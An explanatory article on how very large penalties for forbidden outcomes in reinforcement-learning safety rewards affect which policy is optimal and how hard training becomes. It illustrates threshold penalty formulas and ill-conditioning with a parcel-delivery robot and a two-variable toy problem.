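# Numerical problems of very large penalties in AI safety reward specifications

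## Prohibitions written as penalties

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a program grades the result with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high rewards become more frequent. To prohibit something, a designer can subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever it happens. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), a paper on learned controllers, describes this as a common way to encourage safety and notes a variant in which the negative penalty value replaces the reward.

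A designer can set the penalty to a thousand, or a million, in a task where the reward is otherwise 1. A penalty that large can change which behaviour scores best, and it also changes the quantities the training algorithm works with. It can therefore make the best behaviour harder to find in training, even when it leaves that behaviour optimal.

### A delivery robot and a stairwell

For example, a robot might carry parcels from a mailroom to a desk on the same floor. Each delivery is an episode, which ends when the parcel arrives, time runs out, or the robot rolls through an open door into the stairwell. Arrival earns a reward of 1, and nothing else earns a reward. Entering the stairwell is the forbidden outcome, meaning any state, action or output that the designer wants never to occur, or to occur no more often than a stated limit.

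The return is the sum of rewards over the episode. Designers usually discount later rewards by a factor gamma per step, so that faster deliveries earn more. With gamma at 0.99, a parcel that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.99^15, or 0.86, and one that arrives after 40 steps is worth 0.67. Suppose the 15-step route runs past the stairwell door and, because the wheels slip, about one trip in a hundred ends in the stairwell. The 40-step route goes round the other side of the building, well away from the door. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on a closely related problem, in which an agent crosses a grid containing a square of lava. Reaching the goal is worth 1, each step carries a penalty of 0.1, and each move has a 25% chance of being replaced by a random action.

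A policy is the rule that picks the robot's next move from its sensor readings. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters. A policy-gradient method adjusts them directly. It runs some episodes, then slightly adjusts the parameters so that moves with good results become more probable and moves with bad results become less probable.

The critic, a second network that learns to predict the return from each position, provides a baseline for judging actions. If it predicts 0.60 at the mailroom door and a left turn there leads to 0.86, the estimated advantage of turning left is 0.26. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial chapter on the field's key concepts, defines the advantage of action a in state s as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Here Q is the expected return after taking a and then following the policy, and V is the expected return when the policy also picks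 the first action. The update for a sampled action is proportional to A(s, a) times the gradient of the action's log-probability. Without a critic, such updates vary greatly between batches of episodes. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives this variance as the reason for learning a critic.

Some rewards can't be measured with a sensor. Suppose the robot must also leave a short note with each parcel, and a language model writes it. The policy now chooses words instead of turns, and no simple rule can grade the result. Developers therefore show people pairs of notes, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the answers. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a reward model as a neural network that maps an input and an output to a single score. Developers use one partly because it does most of the grading, which reduces the human feedback they need,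 as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains.

### Three ways to write the same rule

J(π) is the expected return that policy π earns from deliveries alone, and K(π) is its expected cost. The cost is a separate signal that equals 1 when the robot enters the stairwell and 0 otherwise. Since entry ends the episode, K(π) without discounting is the probability that a delivery ends in the stairwell.

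With a **reward penalty**, the designer picks a fixed amount M and trains the policy to maximise J(π) − M·K(π). Papers apply penalties differently, so their penalty values can't be compared directly. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), for example, an unsafe state is a trap that gives a reward of −C at every step from then on, for a discounted total of −100C when gamma = 0.99.

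The designer can write the prohibition as a **constraint** by picking a limit d and asking for the policy with the highest J(π) among those with K(π) ≤ d. This is a constrained Markov decision process. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) proposed it as the standard formalism for safe exploration, meaning trial-and-error learning without unacceptable errors. A limit of d = 0.001 allows one stairwell entry per thousand deliveries. This formulation doesn't set how many parcels are worth one fall, and it doesn't specify how to find the policy.

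Training can multiply the cost by a penalty weight λ and adjust λ as it goes. In the form that *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, the policy π maximises J(π) − λ(K(π) − d), where J is the reward, K is the cost and d is the cost limit, while λ ≥ 0 is adjusted to minimise the same expression. This raises λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the cost is below the limit. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates the difference between fixed and adjustable penalties with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the designer fixes the fine at the start and trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be profitable. If the designer instead fixes an acceptable collision rate, training raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

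When λ is fixed, the term λd is constant, so the expression ranks policies exactly as a reward penalty with M = λ would. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) likewise observe in *Position* that, in deep learning generally, a fixed penalty is the multiplier method without updates to the multiplier.

Researchers disagree about which form is easier to get right. Nangue Tasse and colleagues object that a cost function can be as hard to specify as a reward, and that adding one gives the designer two signals to worry about when one might be enough. They appeal to the "reward hypothesis", the claim that maximising a single cumulative number can capture every goal. Ray and colleagues prefer to specify prohibitions separately from the task, partly because prohibitions are easier to reuse across tasks. A cost for striking a person applies whatever the robot is assembling, while a reward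 for assembling widgets is of little use for assembling doodads.

Optimisation theory adds two further forms, which penalise only the excess over the limit. *CSPO* (2026) writes both as a coefficient times φ(K(π) − d), where φ is zero whenever the policy is within the limit. If φ squares the excess, the penalty is quadratic. If φ is the excess itself, the penalty has a kink at the limit and, under suitable conditions, is exact, meaning that it gives the constrained solution at a finite coefficient. An augmented Lagrangian combines a multiplier with a moderate quadratic penalty.

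| Symbol | Name | Role |
|---|---|---|
| M | reward penalty | fixed amount off the reward at each forbidden outcome |
| d | cost limit | highest expected cost that the designer allows |
| λ (lambda) | multiplier | price per unit of expected cost, which training adjusts |
| ρ (rho) | quadratic coefficient | multiplies the square of the excess over d |
| c | exact-penalty coefficient | multiplies the excess over d itself |

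(Papers on constrained decision processes often write c for the cost signal; K covers that here.)

### "Never" and "at most this often"

Setting d to zero creates a different kind of problem from setting it to a small positive value. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) treats "never" as a restriction on every path the system can take. A robot that is rolling too fast to stop before the stairwell door has not yet broken the rule, but it will. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the system can still avoid failure forever, and obeying a "never" rule means staying inside it. Removing every move that exits the kernel turns the task into an ordinary reward problem with no constraint. The parcel robot must then take the 40-step route every time.

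Now let d be 0.001. The short route ends in the stairwell once in a hundred trips, so the best policy within the limit takes it at random on one delivery in ten. No fixed M singles out this policy. Below a certain M, the short route scores higher and the optimal robot always takes it; above that value, it never does. At exactly that value, both routes and every random mixture of them score the same, including mixtures that break the limit. Massiani and colleagues work through a two-action case with a discount factor of 0.1 and a risk limit of 0.01, where the correct policy takes the risky action with probability 0.1. The tie occurs at a penalty of exactly 10, where all probabilities from 0 to 1 score the same.

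Some tasks cannot be done without any risk of breaking the prohibition. If the wheels could slip into a stairwell on every route, no policy that delivers parcels would have K(π) = 0. Nangue Tasse and colleagues allow for unavoidable accidents by calling a policy safe if it minimises the probability of an unsafe ending. Massiani and colleagues, whose theorems assume no random disturbances, suggest a limit above zero when such disturbances could make any controller fail, and expect that penalising failure would then reduce performance.

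### Why designers reach for enormous numbers

Convenience is a large part of why prohibitions are written as penalties. Ramirez and colleagues note that a fixed penalty leaves a single objective, which standard training software can handle with almost no extra computation per step, and that the method requires little of the problem beyond differentiability. In reinforcement learning, adding the penalty can take one line in the reward function.

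People also choose very large penalties because they feel that no sensible trade could include the outcome. Ray and colleagues give the example of robots that should never injure people while they learn. Someone who feels this way about the stairwell will be uncomfortable writing M = 20, since that seems to treat twenty parcels as worth a fall. A penalty of a million sounds more like a prohibition, although it is still an exchange rate, just a much steeper one.

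The remaining reason is that designers don't know the right value. Ray and colleagues point out that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the matching trade-off, at least none that a designer could check before training. Ramirez and colleagues describe a search for the coefficient that would make half of a neural network's parameters zero; it took seven training runs to get within one percentage point of the target. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) likewise complain that specifying behaviour by hand-tuning a reward takes several rounds. A designer may well therefore prefer to set the penalty too high. If it is too small, the robot ends up in the stairwell, while the harm from too large a penalty is harder to see. Massiani and colleagues even prove that, for the "never" problem, exceeding the required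 size does not harm the optimum.

### Safe, findable, wanted

Suppose the designer sets the penalty M to a million, trains for a week, and gets a robot that never leaves the mailroom. Asking whether the penalty was too large could mean several different things, which discussions of large penalties often conflate.

Whether the optimal policy is safe depends only on the problem as written, not on the algorithm used to solve it. For the robot, one could work this out by hand by comparing J(π) − M·K(π) for the two routes and for staying put. The long route is risk-free and scores 0.67, while staying put scores 0, so the optimal robot delivers its parcels however large M is.

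Whether training finds the optimal policy depends on the algorithm, the network and the sampled episodes. If the long route is optimal and the trained robot idles anyway, the search failed. Ray and colleagues warn that under too severe a penalty "the agent may fail to learn anything". Massiani and colleagues' theorem covers exact solutions, and they caution that with networks and numerical methods an arbitrarily large penalty may lead to poor exploration or an ill-conditioned problem. They leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for a neural-network policy.

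The optimal policy may still not be the one the designer wanted. Suppose even the long route through the building carries a one-in-a-million chance of a slip. At M = 1,000,000 the expected penalty on that route is 1, which is more than the parcel is worth, so idling becomes optimal. The trained robot idles as before, but this time the search succeeded and the specification was at fault. *Reinforcement Learning* similarly distinguishes a misspecified reward from a correct one that is hard to optimise. Constraints do not remove the difficulty, because a designer can list the stairwell and forget the loading ramp as easily in a cost function as in a penalty. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this objection and reply that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs.

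### The long narrow valley

A problem is ill-conditioned when its loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. The loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce, which for a reward problem is the negative of the expected return. It is like the height of the ground on a map where each point is one setting of the network's parameters. Gradient descent repeatedly steps in the direction of steepest descent. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how sharply the ground curves in each direction, and the condition number is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest.

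An ill-conditioned loss is like a long valley with steep walls and a floor that slopes very gently towards a distant low point. A step long enough to make progress along the floor throws the parameters up the opposite wall, while a step short enough to avoid this hardly moves them along the floor. If the walls curve a hundred times as sharply as the floor, the condition number is 100, and a step size that suits the walls closes only about a hundredth of the remaining distance each time. *Why Momentum Really Works*, an illustrated essay on optimisation, describes how training starts well, then slows down as the parameters either jump from side to side or creep. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* cites recent evidence that the training losses of large language models also have this shape, with sharp sides and a low "river" along which most of the lasting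 progress happens.

A large ρ on a squared constraint violation can create walls of this kind. We need a separate calculation to tell whether subtracting a large M from a reward does the same, because M multiplies a probability rather than a squared violation.

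## How large a penalty has to be

The threshold penalty is the smallest M above which every optimal policy avoids the forbidden outcome as far as any policy can. The parcel robot's short route earns 0.86 on the 99 trips in 100 that arrive, so its expected return before penalties is about 0.85, against 0.67 for the long route. The short route also incurs the penalty on one trip in 100, which lowers its expected return by 0.01M. The long route is better once 0.01M exceeds the difference of 0.18, which happens when M passes about 18. A penalty of a million is more than fifty thousand times this threshold.

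The same calculation works for any risky policy and any safer one:

M* = (J(risky) − J(safe)) / (K(risky) − K(safe))

The numerator is the return the robot gives up by being careful, and the denominator is the resulting reduction in risk. With many policies, M has to exceed the largest value of this ratio over all the risky policies, each compared with the best of the safest policies. The formula does not include how bad a fall down the stairs would be.

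A designer who knew J and K for every policy would have little need for training. Theorists therefore look for penalties that are large enough whatever the policies turn out to be, which means using worst-case values in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio.

### Failure within H steps

Garrett Thomas, Yuping Luo and Tengyu Ma derive such a penalty in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. In their example, a car gets too close to a pedestrian to stop in time. It has not hit anyone yet, but every sequence of actions ends in a collision. They call such states irrecoverable and assume that failure follows within H steps of entering one. For the car, H is the time it needs to stop.

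Unsafe states are traps that pay −C per step, all other rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and nothing is random. The derivation compares the best that an unsafe action can do with the worst that a safe one can do. At best, the unsafe action earns r_max for H steps and then −C for the rest of time:

(r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H) / (1 − γ)

A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can stay safe indefinitely, so even with the lowest reward at every step it earns r_min / (1 − γ). Requiring the first quantity to be smaller than the second, and solving for C, gives

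C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1 and gamma = 0.99, the required values are modest when failure comes quickly and grow steeply the later it comes. The last column gives 100C, the equivalent single penalty at the moment of failure.

| Steps to failure, H | Required C per step | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 |

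The required penalty grows because of discounting. A penalty 500 steps away is discounted to less than 1% of its original size, so it has to be more than a hundred times as large to have the same effect on the decision as an immediate one. The real threshold can be much lower than the bound, because few tasks offer the maximum reward at every step before the disaster and the minimum reward everywhere else.

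Thomas, Luo and Ma built the formula into a training algorithm. It learns a model of how the system moves, uses the model to simulate short stretches of experience, and recomputes C from the smallest and largest rewards observed so far. With their simulated horizon of 10 steps, the trap's reward only has to be about a tenth of the reward range below the worst ordinary reward, because the agent receives it forever. On four simulated robots, the algorithm matched or beat the returns of several safe-learning methods that learn without a model, with a fraction of their safety violations. When the researchers set C by hand, larger values produced fewer violations but slower growth in reward. In their theory, the optimum is safe at every C above the bound, so the larger values slow the search for it.

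*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) applies the same argument to agents that learn from a fixed dataset. It replaces the chosen penalty with a calculated ceiling, low enough that unsafe actions always look worse than safe ones, and trains the critic to keep its estimates for unsafe and unfamiliar actions under that ceiling.

### Why exceeding the threshold leaves the optimum alone

Massiani and colleagues prove a more general result. They apply a single penalty when the system enters the failure set, the states it must never visit. They assume deterministic dynamics and an upper limit T on the time between leaving the viability kernel and failing. Under these assumptions, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy of the penalised problem is safe and optimal among safe policies.

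Inside the viability kernel, the agent can always choose a path that never fails, so the value of that path doesn't depend on the penalty M. Outside the kernel, failure is certain, so raising M lowers the values of those states without limit. Once M is large enough, every state outside has a lower value than every state inside, and the optimal policy stops leaving the kernel. Raising M further only lowers the values of states that the policy never enters from inside.

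In continuous time, a sufficient penalty is

M* = (Rτ − V_low)·e^(T/τ) − Rτ

where R is the highest reward rate available outside the kernel, V_low is the lowest value that any state inside the kernel has under the best safe policy, and τ measures the agent's patience. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a τ of about 100 steps. As in the bound of Thomas, Luo and Ma, the required penalty grows exponentially with the time to failure.

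Massiani and colleagues illustrate the formula with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end of the shelf, gains 1 per unit of time while falling off the near end, and breaks when it hits the floor. The formula gives the exact threshold here. With a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2 and τ = 1, the threshold is about 4.4 when the fall takes one unit of time and about 295 when it takes five. More patience usually lowers the threshold, because the robot gives more weight to the crash at the end of the fall. It can also raise the threshold, because a patient robot counts more of the losses on the way to the far end.

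Their satellite example is more useful to a designer. The satellite must hold a certain distance from a planet, and it fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. The researchers kept this failure fixed and changed only the reward for the task:

- With a reward of 1 for sitting at the right distance and speed, and nothing elsewhere, any penalty above zero was enough.
- With a reward of 1 for being near the right distance at any speed, the penalty had to be at least 111. A satellite moving too fast to save itself could now collect rewards on its way to failure.
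- With charges for high speed and for using the thruster, it had to be at least 136. A satellite that could still save itself had to pay for the manoeuvre, so failing early could score better.

In the last two cases, the threshold is two orders of magnitude above the task reward because of how the designer wrote that reward. Fixing the reward might therefore do more good than making the penalty ten times larger. Massiani and colleagues also recommend penalising the earliest state from which failure is inevitable. For the parcel robot, that means penalising a speed and position from which it can't stop before the door, if the designer can identify them, rather than waiting until it is in the stairwell.

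The limit on the time to failure is a strong assumption. In continuous time, it rules out models whose motion varies smoothly with the state, because such models often predict that failure can take arbitrarily long near the edge of the kernel. Massiani and colleagues argue that these predictions are often unrealistic and that modifying the model can restore the limit. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice because very large penalties can cause numerical problems.

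Finding that smallest value is hard because the inputs to the formula include the time to failure and the worst value inside a kernel that the designer usually doesn't know. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) still lists a computable lower bound for the penalty factor as a significant challenge.

### The Minmax penalty

A deterministic model leaves out random slips of the robot's wheels, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues allow for in *ROSARL*. Their tasks have no discounting and run until the agent reaches a terminal state, which may be safe or unsafe. They look for the smallest penalty at unsafe terminal states that makes optimal policies safe whatever the task rewards are, which they call the Minmax penalty.

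Their formula uses two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that eventually end it. The controllability, here κ, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of different policies, one finds the state where their probabilities of a safe ending differ most, and κ is the smallest such difference over all pairs. The reward for an unsafe ending should then be just below

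min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max)·D/κ }

This is the same ratio as for the parcel robot, with worst-case values in the numerator and denominator. A reckless policy can gain at most about (R_max − R_min)·D in task reward, and it incurs the penalty on at least an extra fraction κ of its episodes.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues demonstrate this on a chain of four states. From the start, one action leads towards an unsafe state one step away and the other towards a goal two steps away. Each step carries a penalty of 1. If actions are deterministic and the penalty for entering the unsafe state is no larger than for any other step, the optimal agent enters it, since that ends the episode sooner. Once the unsafe state's penalty exceeds 2, the agent goes to the goal. The formula also gives 2, from a reward range of 1, a diameter of 2 and a controllability of 1. If each action instead has the opposite effect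 with probability p, controllability falls to 1 − 2p. At p = 0.4 it is 0.2, so D/κ is five times D.

### Testing the theorem

According to the 2023 theorem, any penalty larger than the Minmax penalty makes every optimal policy safe, and any smaller penalty makes optimal policies unsafe, in both cases for all task rewards. The second claim is too strong, because a task whose best route is already safe needs no penalty. If the two endings of the deterministic chain are swapped, so that the goal is one step away and the unsafe state is two, the diameter, the controllability and the reward range stay the same, and so does the Minmax penalty of 2. Yet the optimal agent goes to the goal even if the penalty is only 1, because the goal is closer.

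The claim becomes reasonable if it means only that a smaller penalty would fail for some task rewards. Nangue Tasse and colleagues later wrote something close to this in a 2024 conference poster. They define the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that works regardless of task rewards, and use diameter and controllability only to bound it from below and above. They add that estimating the exact value is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general.

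The definition of controllability, taken literally, also causes a problem because it gives κ = 0 whenever two different policies are equally safe, as in a building with two stair-free corridors. The formula would then give an infinite penalty, although the choice between the corridors has nothing to do with safety. In the chain, the researchers avoid this by counting only the policies that differ in a relevant way. The relevant quantity is the gap in risk between the safest policies and the next safest.

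That gap can be very small, which makes the threshold enormous. Suppose the short route past the stairwell ends in a fall once in 10,000 trips instead of once in 100. The route still saves 25 steps, so M now has to exceed about 1,900. If the chance is one in a million, M has to exceed about 190,000. The required penalty grows as the danger shrinks because the robot must give up the same return for a smaller gain in safety. Someone who sets a penalty of a million may want that trade. A designer who would accept one fall in a million trips could use a much smaller penalty, and can specify that preference directly as a cost limit.

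An appendix to *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* runs into the same difficulty when it extends the per-step penalty to random dynamics. It divides actions by a risk level p. An action is safe if some continuation has a chance below p of ever failing. An action is unsafe if every continuation has at least a chance p of ever failing and at least a chance q of failing within H steps. The resulting bound on the penalty C has the denominator qγ^H − p. But the appendix also notes that q cannot exceed p, so with γ below 1 the denominator is always negative and no positive C satisfies the condition.

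The argument works if the two groups are further apart. Let safe actions have a risk of at most p′, where p′ is smaller than qγ^H. With rewards between 0 and 1, a sufficient C is then anything above

(1 − qγ^H) / (qγ^H − p′)

Take gamma = 0.99, H = 10 and q = 0.1. If safe actions have a 1% risk, a penalty C above about 11 per step is enough. If they have a 9% risk, the sufficient value rises to about 2,100. The true thresholds may be well below these values, but the penalty increases with the risk of safe actions, as in the robot example.

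### Letting the agent estimate the penalty

Computing D and κ exactly would require knowing the outcome of every policy from every state, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead have the agent record the highest and lowest values that its critic has predicted for any state. When the agent enters an unsafe state, its reward is the lowest value minus the highest. This amounts to setting κ to 1. If slips are common, accidents lower the critic's predictions, which increases the penalty.

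They tested the method on the lava grid with a form of Q-learning that keeps a table of estimated returns instead of a neural network, and compared it with fixed penalties between 0 and 5. Small penalties produced policies that ended in the lava, and large ones took longer to converge, while the learned penalty balanced safety and convergence speed well. A table has no shared parameters for a large penalty to disturb, so the delay must have another cause. One likely cause is that each visit moves an estimate only a tenth of the way to its target. Starting from zero, an estimate needs about 44 visits to get within 0.01 of −1, and about 110 to get equally close to −1,000. However, the experiment tested no fixed penalty above 5, so it provides little evidence about penalties in the thousands.

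When the probability of a slip was higher, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer paths. Failures still became more common, because the agent starts next to the lava.

Their larger test used Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated navigation tasks. A robot had to reach a goal among hazards, and they made the task harder by ending the episode at any collision, with a reward of −1. They compared an ordinary policy-gradient method, the same method with an adjustable multiplier, and Constrained Policy Optimization, which limits expected cost at each update. The last two had a cost limit of zero. Averaged over ten runs, all three methods produced policies that earned high returns but still collided at a fairly high rate. Adding the learned penalty to the ordinary method greatly reduced collisions but also lowered returns. These results are good evidence that a penalty of 1 was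 too small for the task, but weaker evidence for the formula, since a well-chosen fixed penalty might have done as well.

The update rule can also produce very large penalties that no one chose. Suppose the highest predicted value is 1 and the worst state leads to an unsafe ending with probability k. Ignoring other rewards, the lowest predicted value is about −kM, so the rule sets the next M to kM + 1. M settles at 1/(1 − k), which is 2 for k = 0.5 and 100 for k = 0.99. If k = 1, as for a robot already rolling too fast to stop, M never settles, because the rule raises the penalty again each time the critic's predictions reach it. The penalty can't fall either, because the agent stores the most extreme predictions it has ever made.

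Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) have since made this method the focus of a paper, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, for the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference. The method sets the penalty for unsafe transitions to the gap between the highest and lowest estimated state values. They emphasise that it works with any underlying algorithm and adds no settings to tune, and report that it learns safe policies in complex continuous-control tasks. A penalty based on the critic's estimates at least starts on the scale of the task, which a hand-picked penalty of one million usually doesn't.

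### What the theorems take for granted

These results all concern the policy that an exact solver would find, but many training algorithms also reward the policy for staying somewhat random, which helps it explore. Such a policy gives every available action some probability. In a common form, the Boltzmann policy, the odds of a safe action over an unsafe one are e^(g/α), where g is the difference in their estimated returns and α sets the amount of randomness. To keep the unsafe action's probability below one in a thousand, g has to be about 7α, and to keep it below one in a million, about 14α. The penalty doesn't have to be enormous, but no finite penalty brings the probability to zero. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that, for policies of this kind, a large enough finite penalty keeps the risk within any chosen tolerance. Thomas, Luo and Ma proved their bound for a policy that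 always picks the best action, but their experiments used an algorithm that rewards randomness.

*Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) takes the same cautious view of large penalties in training a language model for emotional-support conversations. In high-risk situations, the model earns a positive reward for a safe strategy and a penalty for anything else. As the penalty grows without limit, the probability of a safe strategy approaches 1. The paper presents this as motivation rather than a guarantee, because the actual penalty is finite and the model sometimes tries random strategies during training. After training, safe strategies had the advantage in 90.8% of high-risk samples.

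Neural networks weaken the theory in another way. The proof by Massiani and colleagues needs the values of safe states to be independent of the values of doomed ones, but a network uses the same parameters for both. A correction that lowers its prediction for the stairwell can therefore also lower its prediction for the corridor outside. Policy updates have a similar problem. *FAITH* (2026), which proposes a safety filter for complex systems, points out that in penalty methods the task and the safety term compete within each update, and that when the two conflict, an improvement in safety can undo progress on the task. An exact solver avoids this problem because it compares finished policies.

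Ending an episode at failure also matters more in training than in the proofs. The theorems assume that failure ends the episode, because an agent that can continue may earn back part of the penalty, which raises the threshold. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm that had to reach a goal among pillars. In early runs, touching a pillar ended the episode, and the version without an extra reward term for keeping its distance ended up colliding 100% of the time. The researchers then let the arm pass through the pillars with a penalty of 0.2 per step, so that it could still reach the goal and learn from doing so.

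Finally, the proofs assume that the penalty applies exactly when the forbidden outcome occurs. If the stairwell sensor misses half of all falls at random, the parcel robot's threshold doubles from about 18 to about 36, but a penalty set with a generous margin would still be large enough. False alarms are harder to handle. If the sensor goes off by mistake on one long-route trip in a thousand, then once M passes about 670, the robot scores better by staying in the mailroom than by delivering. No penalty can make up for a systematic gap in detection. If a second stairwell door has no sensor and the quickest route runs past it, that route stays optimal however large M is.

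## Ill-conditioning and whether it carries over to reward penalties

Optimisation textbooks warn that very large coefficients on quadratic penalties make a problem ill-conditioned. Whether this warning also applies to the parcel robot's reward penalty depends on where the ill-conditioning comes from.

### A toy problem with two unknowns

Take the problem of minimising

(x1 − 1)²/2 + (x2 − 1)²/2, subject to x1 = 0

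The best point is (1, 1) without the constraint and (0, 1) with it. The quadratic penalty method drops the constraint and adds ρx1²/2 to the objective. Setting the derivative with respect to x1 to zero gives x1 − 1 + ρx1 = 0, so the penalised solution has x1 = 1/(1 + ρ). This violates the constraint for any finite ρ, and reducing the violation to 0.001 requires ρ = 999.

The Hessian's eigenvalues are 1 + ρ in the x1 direction and 1 in the x2 direction, so its condition number is 1 + ρ. Wang, Teng and Perdikaris (2020), in *Understanding and mitigating gradient pathologies in Physics-informed neural networks*, recall the classical result that the step size in gradient descent must stay below 2 divided by the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is the steepest curvature in any direction. A step size of 0.1 satisfies this limit at ρ = 10. At ρ = 999, it multiplies the error in x1 by −99 at every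 step, so three steps enlarge the error about a millionfold.

A step size of 1/(1 + ρ) is safe. It corrects x1 in one step but removes only a fraction 1/(1 + ρ) of the remaining error in x2 per step.

| ρ | Violation | Condition number | Steps to cut the x2 error a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 11 | 73 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 100 | about 690 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 1,000 | about 6,900 |
| 999,999 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | about 6.9 million |

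The penalty doesn't involve x2, but it makes x2 converge slowly. Even the best fixed step size, 2/(2 + ρ), only halves the number of steps for large ρ. De Ryck, Bonnet and colleagues (2023) prove more generally, in *An operator preconditioning perspective on training in physics-informed machine learning*, that for approximately linear models the number of steps needed to reach an error ε grows in proportion to the condition number times ln(1/ε).

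How large ρ has to be depends on the multiplier, which is the rate at which the objective would improve if the constraint were relaxed slightly. Here the multiplier equals 1. For large ρ, the violation is roughly the multiplier divided by ρ. If the first term of the objective were (x1 − 0.01)²/2 instead, a ρ of 9 would reduce the violation to 0.001, which required a ρ of 999 before. *Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints* (2026) gives this as a reason penalty methods often work well in practice with a moderate ρ.

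### One steep direction per constraint

With many unknowns and several constraints, the Hessian near the penalised solution is approximately

B + ρAᵀA

B collects the curvature of the objective and of the constraints, and it stays moderate. A has one row per constraint, which holds the gradient of that constraint. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a textbook chapter, explains that AᵀA has only as many nonzero eigenvalues as there are independent constraints, so the same number of Hessian eigenvalues grow with ρ while the rest approach constants. An inequality constraint contributes only if the current point violates it. A problem with a million unknowns and three active constraints therefore has three steep directions, and the step size must be small enough for those three, which makes progress slow along the other 999,997.

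The steepness depends on the choice of unknowns. *PMosFM* (2026) includes a theorem for linear constraints that replaces the unknowns with coordinates that automatically satisfy the constraint, so the Hessian in those coordinates doesn't depend on the penalty weight. In the toy problem, this means fixing x1 at 0 and searching over x2 alone. For the robot, it resembles removing the moves that lead into the stairwell instead of penalising them.

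The toy problem has a straight valley, which makes it easier in one respect. The textbook chapter has another example, minimising x1 + x2 on the circle x1² + x2² = 2, where the answer is (−1, −1). At ρ = 1 the penalised minimum is near (−1.1, −1.1). At ρ = 10 it is much closer to the answer, but it lies in a trough that curves round the circle, and a method that moves in straight lines has to take short steps to stay in the trough. Constraints on a neural network's outputs are usually curved in its parameters too. *PENEX* (2025), which trains classifiers under a constraint on their outputs, reports that a large ρ makes the loss surface ill-conditioned in practice, and uses a compromise value.

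### A partial defence from numerical analysis

Unlike gradient descent, Newton's method uses the Hessian as well as the gradient. It in effect divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature in that direction, and it solves the toy problem in one step at any ρ.

The traditional worry about Newton's method was rounding error. Each step s comes from a system of linear equations with the Hessian as its matrix, and a computer can lose many digits when it solves a badly conditioned system. Gould, in *Penalty and augmented Lagrangian methods for equality constrained optimization*, shows a way round this under the heading "The ill-conditioning is benign". He introduces an extra unknown w = ρ(As + v), where v is the current violation. With g for the gradient of the original objective, the equations become

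Bs + Aᵀw = −g

As − w/ρ = −v

In the rewritten matrix, ρ appears only as 1/ρ, which is small. For the toy problem at ρ = 999, the rewrite reduces the condition number from 1,000 to about 2.6. The extra unknown has a value of 0.999, which is a good estimate of the multiplier.

According to *A Primal-Dual Augmented Lagrangian* (Gill and Robinson, 2008), researchers used to blame ill-conditioning for the poor results of penalty methods on some problems. Work on interior-point methods from the mid-1980s then made it evident that ill-conditioning is "not necessarily the reason for poor numerical performance".

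An enormous ρ can still cause problems, even with Newton's method. In *Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, Saunders (2019) derives a system equivalent to Gould's and notes that it "contains no large numbers", but warns that this "doesn't save the quadratic penalty method". While the violation is still large, even an accurately computed step can lead away from the constraint. The bending trough is a further obstacle because Newton's method approximates the function with a quadratic, which matches a narrow curved trough only over a short distance.

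Deep learning can make little use of the defence in any case. The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has 10¹² entries, and solving a system of that size at every update is infeasible for most training runs. Training therefore relies on first-order steps, the kind that are slow on the toy problem. These steps use the gradient and perhaps a running record of its size.

Some researchers are trying to reduce the computation needed to use curvature in reinforcement learning. *Curvature-Equilibrated Policy Optimization for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures curvature only within the small subspace spanned by the current and recent gradients. *Second-Order Actor-Critic Methods for Discounted MDPs via Policy Hessian Decomposition* (2026) computes products of an approximate Hessian with a vector, which avoids storing the matrix, and drops one part of the Hessian because estimates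 of it vary too much. Neither method gives the exact Newton step that Gould's argument assumes.

### A reward penalty is linear in behaviour

The quadratic penalty needs a very large ρ because its slope shrinks with the violation. Near x1 = 0 the slope of ρx1²/2 is almost zero, so the objective can always push x1 slightly off the constraint. A reward penalty subtracts the same amount for every accident, whether it is the first or the second in a thousand trips, so the penalty per accident stays constant as accidents become rarer.

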